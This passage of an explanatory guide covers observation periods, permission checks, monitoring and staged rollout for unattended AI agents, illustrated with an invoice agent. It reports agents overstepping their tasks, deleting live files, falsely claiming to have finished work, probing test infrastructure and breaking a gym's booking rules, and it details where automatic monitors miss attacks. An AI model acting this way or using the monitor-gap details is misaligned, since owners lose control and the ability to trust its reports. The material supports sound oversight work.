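The old record keeps some value after a restart. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the habit of either reusing past evidence in full or throwing it all away. In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. A thousand failure-free trials under the old conditions then replace about 120 under the new. Further old trials help less and less, because the doubt about whether they apply remains.

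An owner shouldn't apply that exchange rate to a model update. The example changes the car's surroundings but keeps its software the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The exchange rate also depends on good reasons to think that the new situation is no worse. Being newer isn't a good enough reason, since updates degraded Claude Code in spring 2026.

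Frequent updates can prevent any one version of an agent from running long enough to prove much. At 20 runs a day, an owner who installs a new release every week gets at most 140 runs per version, so the bound never falls below 2.1%. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days that April. If every number in between was a release, an owner who installed each one would have averaged 13 runs per version. Pinning the version for the length of the trial avoids this. An urgent security fix should still go in, even though the owner may have to restart the count.

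### New permissions bring new failures

The invoice agent made no payments during its two weeks, so it could not have made a wrong one. With n = 0, the formula does not rule out any error rate.

Some of the old evidence still helps. If the agent misread an account number in fewer than 1.1% of entries, it will probably misread them about as rarely when it makes payments. But money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, while a wrong entry can be corrected, so a failure rate that was acceptable for entries could be far too high for payments.

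Paying can also fail in ways that data entry can't, and two weeks of flawless entries provide no evidence about those failures. For example, if the bank's system is slow to reply, the harness may treat the payment request as failed and send it again, paying the supplier twice.

The trial measured the agent and the bookkeeper together, because each entry the bookkeeper corrected became part of the records that the agent consulted in later runs. Removing the bookkeeper also changes those records, since an early mistake can then stay in the accounts and serve as an example for the next invoice.

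The owner could let the agent prepare payments for a person to approve, and count how many proposals were right. This gives evidence about how well the agent chooses the amount and recipient, but not about what happens after the money is sent. If the resulting bound on the error rate is still too loose, the owner has to limit the damage an error can do instead of waiting longer.

### Waiting a number of days

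Many waiting periods last a set number of days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced one at Anthropic, which Amodei runs. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

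The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Its critics also judge it by how much delay it provides. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favourable. In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait for every new AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique.

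Days are the right unit for a delay, because its purpose is to gain calendar time. But the value of the same 14 days as an observation period depends on the runs and checks they contain, and the commitment, as Häggström quotes it, sets no number of either. The wait forbids only one use of the model, research on improving future models, so even a million well-checked runs during the wait would include none of that research. They could still reveal general faults in the model.

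Runs are a better unit than days when each run has its own small chance of failure. After fourteen days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate per run is 19% for an agent that runs once a night and about 0.01% for one that runs 2,000 times a day, yet both agents satisfy a rule of "two weeks without trouble".

Days are a better unit than runs when a failure depends on time passing. A password may expire after 30 days, a log may take weeks to fill a disk, and a report may run only once a month. A two-week observation period that starts on a random date includes the end of a month slightly less than half the time, however many runs the agent does. Outsiders also need time to find faults in a new release. Anthropic took 15 days to fix Claude Code's reasoning bug, and more runs on one owner's machine would not have sped up the fix.

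Most agents can fail in both ways, so a sensible trial has a minimum for each and ends when the agent has met both. For the invoice agent, the minimums might be 300 independent runs and one complete month-end, plus a week for suppliers to complain.

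## Monitoring: who or what catches a bad action

Once the bookkeeper stops checking every invoice, the owner needs another way to learn about the agent's mistakes. Monitoring can stop a bad action before it takes effect, such as a payment to the wrong account. It can also reveal a failure soon afterwards, such as a duplicate payment that the bank can still recall, or expose a slow decline over weeks, such as a rise in wrong entries from one a month to three.

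Stopping a bad action and noticing that an agent is getting worse require different tools. An approval prompt can stop a payment, but it doesn't show that the agent has been getting worse since March. A monthly count of corrections would show the decline, but too late to stop any of the payments.

### Approval by a person or by software

Permissions can make some actions impossible. To stop any other action in time, a person or a program has to judge it before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human review with auto mode, Claude Code's automatic action check.

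A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

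| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both rates have a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. Using the testers as a second check would also have helped very little. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the first check allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

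Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the check's rate stayed the same. Differences between testers could explain part of the drop, since people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But an agent that asks for approval 200 times in a night would take its owner well past 50 prompts.

Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval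 and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

Two outside companies tested the check against deliberate attacks. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the stronger check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

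Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result.

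### Why people stop reading prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The experiment with the planted command is better evidence of carelessness, since every tester should have refused that command.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan describes an outcome in ordinary language, while a command may be one of dozens that look alike. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, so the two figures don't measure attention alone. They still suggest that people will review more carefully if an owner asks them to approve a plan and a few irreversible steps instead of every command.

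Hospitals have had the same trouble with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. People may be overloaded by too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they may be desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Shorter shifts might help with overload, but a rested reviewer can still disregard a prompt that has been harmless many times before.

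*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a literature review, reports that doctors override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts in current systems. At two large medical centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

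People quickly get used to computer warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports that the change is also visible in brain scans.

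Dangerous commands are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people searching pictures for a target can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most a tenth of the pictures contain one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses more to wandering attention than to poor eyesight or judgment. Approving commands is similarly monotonous, and danger is similarly rare, though reading a command is not the same as searching a picture.

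Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, it showed the command that ran a setup script but not the code inside the script.

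*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives a similar example. An agent proposes a standard command to clean up and rebuild a program, which is harmless in one project but destructive in another whose build tool behaves differently. A useful approval prompt would therefore state what the command will change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also recommends showing whether the user can undo the change. According to the study, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working more than growing trust in the agent. A month of approvals may therefore be weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

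Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

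Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they give little reason to expect that a safety briefing would get developers to review actions closely.

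### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of the check, and the product documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, describes its current behaviour. With a few exceptions, the harness handles each proposed action in this order:

1. If one of the owner's rules covers the action, the harness follows the rule. It sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
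2. If the action only reads something or edits a file in the project folder, the harness allows it.
3. It sends other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to a second model.
4. If the second model blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

Edits in the project folder skip review by the second model because version control normally makes them reversible. If a project has no version control, its owner lacks that protection, and the edits still go unreviewed.

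The second model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it would allow the action, the action runs. Otherwise the model looks at the same material again, reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

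| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer look removes most of the false blocks but misses more bad actions. The miss rate for overstepping comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic published these figures for an earlier model, so they may not apply exactly to the current check.

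The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations and generally not the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway its decisions, and hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. But it also lacks context. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent cancels number 4127, the second model can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

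Some other monitors rely on the agent's visible reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming weaker evidence, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Owners can reduce this ambiguity by listing the files, accounts or jobs the agent may change.

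The check also enforces limits the user states in conversation, so it will block an upload after the user writes "don't push". But it re-reads the conversation each time instead of storing a rule, so the limit disappears if compaction removes the message, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

### When the check hands back to a person

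After the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code pauses it and shows approval prompts again. The check resumes if the user approves the action in the prompt.

Three blocks in a row are a strong warning. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, each independently, it would wrongly block three particular actions in a row only about once in 16 million times. A streak usually means the agent keeps trying the same forbidden thing, or the check lacks information about the owner's systems. Twenty blocks in total are weaker evidence, because the check would wrongly block a well-behaved agent that many times in about 5,000 actions.

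In an unattended run, there may be nobody to take over. According to the engineering account, Claude Code ends such a run when it reaches the limit. But according to the newer documentation, if a non-interactive run has no way to ask for approval, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

An invoice agent could therefore fail to save entries all night and still finish normally. This can also happen without the check, because non-interactive runs of recent versions start in manual mode unless the owner chooses another. In manual mode, the harness blocks any action that needs approval and doesn't have it. Either way, the owner needs a separate alarm for blocked actions.

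### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic tested its own product and chose both the comparison and what to publish. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Independent tests in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found higher miss rates, especially when requests left the limits of the task unclear.

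The testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose customers' data is at stake has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to complete a study, so 13.6% may be too low for careful engineers. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps usually does something that looks like a sensible next step, so real cases could be harder for both people and software to catch. The experiment is good evidence that bored reviewers miss obvious dangers, but little evidence of how well an expert who examines one database change a week would do.

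Refusal rates also need to be read together with false blocks, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the experiment and been useless for work.

The session comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode for work on production infrastructure and verifying each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can cause serious harm, so they would look worse even if manual approval were safer.

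The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual sessions and sessions with the check at different rates. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 with the check, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions, as Anthropic found, even though the two methods were equally safe.

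"Manual approval" also didn't always mean that a person saw the command. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. The comparison is therefore between the automatic check and manual approval as people use it in practice. The check is the better choice for an owner who would otherwise click through every prompt.

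For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. The two approaches work well together, because a person can review a few dangerous actions carefully if the agent's permissions already block most of the others.

### What to record and when to raise an alarm

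Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. A useful record for an unattended agent doesn't have to be large:

| Job | What to record | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a bad action | Every proposed action, its exact target, and any block with its reason | Three blocks in a row, use of a credential meant for other work, or a deletion or payment above a set limit |
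| Notice a failure soon | The result in the real system, near misses, cost, duration, and the start and end of each run | A result that differs from the agent's report, a run that costs or lasts twice as much as usual, or no sign that a scheduled run finished |
| Find slow decline | Corrections, blocks and near misses per 100 runs, and results on fixed test tasks | A rate clearly above the one during the observation period |

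The name in a command can be misleading. In one case, an agent followed links out of a test folder and deleted 48,218 live files. The record should therefore show where each path really leads and how many files changed. Limiting the number of changes is even better, since a limit of 100 deletions would have stopped that agent within a fifth of a second.

The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Occasionally comparing it with the bank's or cloud provider's records also helps, since harness logs can be incomplete.

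### Noticing a failure soon afterwards

Wu and colleagues found that 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, so the owner needs to check the result in the real system. After each night's run, a small program could count the invoices that arrived and the new entries in the accounts, and check for duplicate invoice numbers. It should read the accounts directly instead of asking the agent for the count.

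This would catch missing and duplicate entries, but not an invoice booked to the wrong department. To find such mistakes, the bookkeeper can check a random sample of entries. If the agent gets one entry wrong every day and the bookkeeper checks 5 of the day's 20, the bookkeeper has a 25% chance of finding a wrong entry on the first day and a 76% chance within five days. The sample has to be random because if the agent picked the cases it found doubtful, it would leave out the errors it is confident about.

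The owner needs a separate alarm for when the agent goes silent, because a crashed agent can't report its own failure. An owner who receives messages only about problems will assume that a crashed agent is working. If the invoice run usually ends by 2:40, a program on another machine could alert the owner if it hasn't received a signal by 3:30. The program that checks the accounts should send that signal, and only after the result has passed. Otherwise, an agent that stopped halfway could still send it. The owner can test the alarm by skipping a run on purpose.

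Monitoring cost and duration catches other faults. A job that normally takes 40 minutes and has been running for three hours may be retrying the same failed step. One that ends after two minutes may have done nothing, so the alarm needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. A hard limit on time or spending that stops the run is often better than an alarm in the middle of the night.

Blocked actions and other near misses deserve attention even though they caused no harm. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A check flagged the commands in time, but an owner in that position should still ask why the agent had enough access to try them.

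AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after agents in a security test took action against real people, the institute added live monitoring and also tightened the agents' internet access.

One kind of alarm can catch what another misses. In another test by AISI, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's test infrastructure, and this triggered a security alert. This kind of alarm relies on network activity, so it doesn't depend on another model judging the agent's intentions correctly.

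Too many alarms cause the same problem as too many approval prompts, because people soon stop reading them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a night and one is dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic measured for its two-stage check, the check would block about four harmless actions a night and have a five-in-six chance of catching the dangerous one. If every block woke the owner, roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

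It's better to send immediate alerts only for blocked actions that involve payments, credentials, mass deletions or similar dangers, and to put the other blocked actions in one list each morning. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted something similar: a single alert when all the blood tests a doctor had ordered were back.

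### Finding a slow decline

A gradual decline can go unnoticed because each run looks much like the last. If corrections rise by 10% a month, no single month looks alarming, but the number roughly triples in a year. The owner should therefore compare each month with the observation period rather than with the month before.

Suppose the bookkeeper checks 100 random entries a month and corrected an average of two a month during the observation period. An alarm set at six corrections in a month would go off by chance about once in sixty months. If the true rate tripled to six a month, the alarm would have about a 55% chance of going off in the first month and 80% within two. A rise from two to three would usually take much longer to detect. Checking more entries would help. Running the same test tasks every week would also help, because their difficulty stays the same while the real invoices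 change.

It is also useful to record why people correct the agent. The most common reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An owner who logs only dangerous actions would therefore miss much of what people correct, including early signs that an update has made the agent worse at following instructions.

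If corrections become rarer, the owner can plant known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, to find out whether the bookkeeper is still checking. If the bookkeeper finds nine out of ten planted errors in January but only four out of ten in June, a fall in corrections over those months isn't evidence that the agent has improved. The owner can also use the share found as the detection rate when calculating the bound on the agent's failure rate.

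Planted errors should go into copies or carry a hidden mark, so that none becomes a real payment. They may also help keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to include short periods with many targets and tell people how they had done. It also led to more false alarms, which in the accounts department would mean a second look at a few correct invoices.

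## Widening autonomy in stages

A staged rollout grants an agent autonomy in steps, each with conditions for moving up or back. The owner uses observation periods and monitoring to decide when those conditions are met. The owner still has to choose which permission to grant next and limit the damage the agent could do with it.

### Four ways to widen autonomy

An owner can let an agent take more kinds of action, work on more valuable targets, run for longer, or serve more people. Each change brings different risks. An invoice agent that gains permission to pay bills can fail in ways it couldn't when it only entered data. Raising the largest bill it may pay from $200 to $2,000 may leave its failure rate the same, but a single failure can cost ten times as much. Longer runs can trigger compaction, which may drop an instruction. If a second department starts using the agent, the agent's record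 won't cover that department's suppliers and invoice layouts.

It's best to make one change at a time. If the owner adds payments and a second department in the same week and errors follow, it will be hard to tell which change to reverse.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in stages. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes the rollout. GovTech started in October 2025 with its own employees, on systems that were not critical infrastructure, and didn't let the agents connect to external tool servers. The second phase adds developers at other agencies and then contractors. GovTech's own developers get new tool connections before the rest of the government does, so the people with the most experience of the agents find any problems first.

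### Five stages

The third column of the table lists the evidence an agent needs before it leaves a stage.

| Stage | What takes effect | Evidence for moving up | What moves the agent back | Who decides to move it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past work | Nothing | Right results on every kind of work, including old problem cases | It is already at the lowest stage | The person who runs the agent |
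| Shadow run | Nothing | Enough varied current work without a severe error | A new model or harness, or a severe error | The person who does the work now |
| Approval of each action | Whatever a person approves | Few corrections, and proof that the reviewer still reads | A severe error, or a rise in corrections | The owner of the affected records |
| Unattended reversible actions | Everything the owner can undo | Clean random samples and a successful test restore | A severe error, or an action that proves hard to undo | The person who would answer for an irreversible loss |
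| Unattended irreversible actions within limits | Small irreversible actions as well | A longer record, before anyone raises the limits | Any wrong irreversible action, or an attempt to get around a limit | The same person, for each higher limit |

Moving an agent up a stage should take a deliberate decision, but anyone who sees a failure should be able to move it back easily, and the harness should do so automatically after certain events. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, recommends such automatic restrictions. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

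Suppose the company with the invoice agent had planned its rollout this way from the start. It receives 20 invoices a day and wants the agent to enter them, draft replies to suppliers and eventually pay small bills. It defines a severe failure as a wrong amount, a wrong recipient, a double payment or a reply that reveals another supplier's terms. The agent moves to the next stage only if it has no severe failures and makes minor mistakes in at most 2% of runs.

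In the replay, the agent redoes work for which the company already has the right answers. The company chooses 200 old invoices at random and adds 100 awkward ones, such as credit notes and duplicates. For each invoice, it gives the agent a copy of the accounts as they stood on the day the invoice arrived, so that the agent can't look up the bookkeeper's entry.

The agent treats nine credit notes as bills, so it stays at this stage. The company corrects the instructions and then tests the agent on different credit notes, because the correction may work only for the ones that prompted it. The company also has the agent process each invoice several times to check for inconsistent results.

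In a shadow run, the agent proposes actions on real work, but the harness carries out none of them. The bookkeeper processes the same invoices without seeing the proposals. Over three weeks that include a month-end, the agent handles 300 invoices and disagrees with the bookkeeper on 11. The bookkeeper is wrong about four, the agent makes minor mistakes on five, and the other two are matters of taste. Five mistakes in 300 invoices is 1.7%, so the agent moves up to the next stage.

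A shadow run can't show how the agent handles the results of its own actions. For example, if the agent's payment requests never reach the bank, it never has to deal with a slow or confusing reply.

For the next six weeks, the bookkeeper approves or rejects every action. The agent proposes 600 entries and 300 payments of up to $200. The bookkeeper rejects very few, which IMDA treats as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, so the company also plants 20 errors. The bookkeeper catches 18 of them and finds no severe failures among the real payments. At that 90% detection rate, the severe failure rate for payments could still be as high as 1.1%.

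The agent then starts entering invoices without approval. Over four weeks, the bookkeeper checks 100 random entries and finds no severe failures, so the rate of severe failures could still be as high as 3%. That would be too high for payments but is acceptable for entries, because the company can correct them. Replies remain drafts, and the bookkeeper still approves payments.

These stages take over three months, and a model or harness update during that time would restart the count. So the company pins the current version and tests each new version in a replay, then in a shadow run alongside the pinned one. The bookkeeper doesn't have to go back to entering every invoice by hand during the tests.

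### Damage limits to set up first

A stage should begin only after the owner has set up and tested limits on the damage the agent can do during it. In an example from IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD is taking this approach by building software to enforce its rules on agents before enabling the highest levels of autonomy.

| Before this stage | Set up | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A test copy with no live credentials and no links to live files | Try to reach the live system from the copy |
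| Shadow run | A credential that can only read | Try to change a record with it |
| Approval of each action | Narrow write permissions, and backups the agent can't reach | Restore a backup on another machine, and try to delete one with the agent's credential |
| Unattended reversible actions | Delayed deletion, a cap on actions per hour and a way to stop the agent | Recover a deleted dummy file, and stop a run halfway |
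| Unattended irreversible actions | Spending caps and a list of permitted recipients | Request a payment one dollar over the cap |

The service that receives a command should enforce the limits on a credential, because the agent may ignore its instructions. PocketOS lost its live database partly because a token had broader permissions than the company intended. Testing a credential with a harmless command that it should not allow can reveal such a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done.

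Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, goes further with an agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, before each payroll the human resources director issues a new credential that specifies which employee records the agent can access and limits the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything it doesn't allow. If the agent misreads a salary, it still can't exceed the total limit, but it could pay employees the wrong amounts.

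A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite it. The owner also has to keep backups longer than it takes to notice damage. If a company keeps them for 14 days and discovers after three weeks that the agent has been corrupting supplier records, every remaining copy contains some of the damage.

With delayed deletion, a delete command moves files to a holding area, and a separate program erases them after, say, 30 days. The agent must not be able to empty the holding area or change the delay, or it could still destroy the files during a cleanup task.

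A stop button is of little use if the agent works much faster than people can react. If a person had needed one minute to stop the cleanup script that destroyed 48,218 live files, the script would have deleted about 32,000 files by then. With a cap of 100 deletions an hour, it would have deleted at most 100 in that minute.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) argues that companies need to know how quickly they can stop an agent. It quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The most dependable way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials, since a message asking it to stop works only if the agent reads and follows it. The owner also has to cancel any queued payments and stop any other agents that the agent started, and a drill shows how long all this takes.

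Restoring a backup can cause harm. If the company restores the previous night's accounts at noon, the bills that the agent paid that morning will look unpaid, and it may pay them again. The company has to compare the accounts with the bank's records before it turns payments back on, and it's much better to learn this in a rehearsal than in an emergency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends drills for recovery as well as for detection and response. It also recommends verifying and strengthening an agent's containment before letting it resume.

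### Actions that nobody can undo

An owner can limit how many emails an agent sends, restrict the recipients and delay each message by ten minutes. A follow-up email can correct a mistake in an earlier one. But once a supplier has read an email that reveals a rival's prices, neither a follow-up nor a backup can undo the disclosure.

IMDA lists sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data as irreversible actions, but in practice some are easier to undo than others. Delayed deletion makes most deletions reversible for a while. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but success can depend on how quickly the company notices and whether the recipient cooperates. A signed contract creates obligations that the company usually can't cancel alone.

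A useful test is to ask who would have to cooperate to undo the action. The company can correct an entry in its own accounts by itself, but it needs the recipient's help to recover a payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The task sounded harmless, and the user hadn't explicitly approved either action. The user's own backups wouldn't have helped, because the damage was to another person's place in the gym's system.

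Teams can easily classify too many actions as reversible. Dayos, a business-software company, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. In its account for IMDA, about 60% of requests are fully reversible, so an agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

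Sorting the work by reversibility before automating it is sensible, but the fully reversible group includes password resets and access requests. Dayos can withdraw access the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the person read in the meantime. Whether an access request is reversible therefore depends on what the access opens, and a fortnightly audit would find the mistake much too late to keep a confidential file secret.

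The invoice company therefore keeps the agent's replies to suppliers as drafts, with one exception. The agent can send a fixed message confirming receipt of an invoice, but only to the supplier's address on file. It can't add anything to the message, so a mistake would cause confusion at worst.

### Paying small bills

By the end of the four weeks of unattended entries, the bookkeeper has approved 500 small payments without finding a severe failure. Allowing for errors the bookkeeper would miss, this implies a severe failure rate of at most about 0.7%. The finance director lets the agent pay bills of up to $200 by itself, with a limit of $1,000 a day. Payments can go only to bank accounts on a list that the agent can't edit, and the payment service holds each one for two hours so that someone can cancel it.

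At ten payments a day and 250 working days a year, a failure rate of 0.7% would mean about 17 wrong payments a year. If each was for the full $200 and the company recovered nothing, it would lose about $3,300.

With a limit of $2,000 per bill and a higher daily limit to match, the same calculation gives $33,000. The company would need 5,000 clean payments, which would take two years, to bring that back down to $3,300 through a better record alone, whereas lowering the limit would reduce the possible loss immediately.

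On the twelfth day, a supplier sends a reminder about a $140 bill that the company has already paid. The reminder has the original invoice number with "-R" added. The agent mistakes the reminder for a new bill, and the harness's duplicate check, which compares only invoice numbers, misses it. The next morning, the bookkeeper finds the second payment on the bank statement.

One failure in about 620 payments raises the bound only slightly, to 0.8%. But the agent would probably make the same mistake with every reminder of this kind, and several could arrive in one week. The company had also decided in advance that payments would return to the approval stage after any wrong payment. Without that rule, it might have dismissed a $140 error as bad luck. The agent continues to enter invoices without approval because the bookkeeper can still correct a wrong entry.

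The company changes the duplicate check to hold any bill that matches the supplier and amount of a payment from the past 60 days. It replays 30 old reminders, and the new check holds them all. Because several suppliers charge the same fee every month, the check also holds some genuine bills, which the bookkeeper now has to look at.

The repair restarts the count for payments. The agent needs another 300 approved payments, six weeks' worth, before it can pay bills by itself again. Its failure rate could then be as high as 1.1%, so the finance director lowers the limit to $120 per bill, which keeps the possible loss at about $3,300 a year.

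If someone had cancelled the second payment during the two-hour hold, the company would have lost nothing, but the agent should still have moved back. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting criteria for near misses as well as incidents, because near misses can reveal weaknesses in the safeguards. This one would have revealed the same fault in the duplicate check.

### Official guidance in 2026

In joint guidance published on 1 May (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to deploy agents gradually, increasing access and autonomy in phases. They recommend evaluating the agent continuously to decide when to widen its scope and when to reduce its autonomy after failures. They also recommend that a person approve high-impact actions in advance, and that an agent stop and refer the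 matter to a person when it is uncertain.

The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would exclude paying suppliers and much of the work that companies already give to agents. The agencies wrote partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which helps explain their caution. A small company that sets a $200 payment limit for its agent could reasonably accept more risk.

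The guidance describes a scenario close to that of the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments in the agent's name. Months of successful runs beforehand would not have prevented this, because nobody was attacking the agent then. Owners should check at every stage what an agent can reach, even when its work has been flawless.

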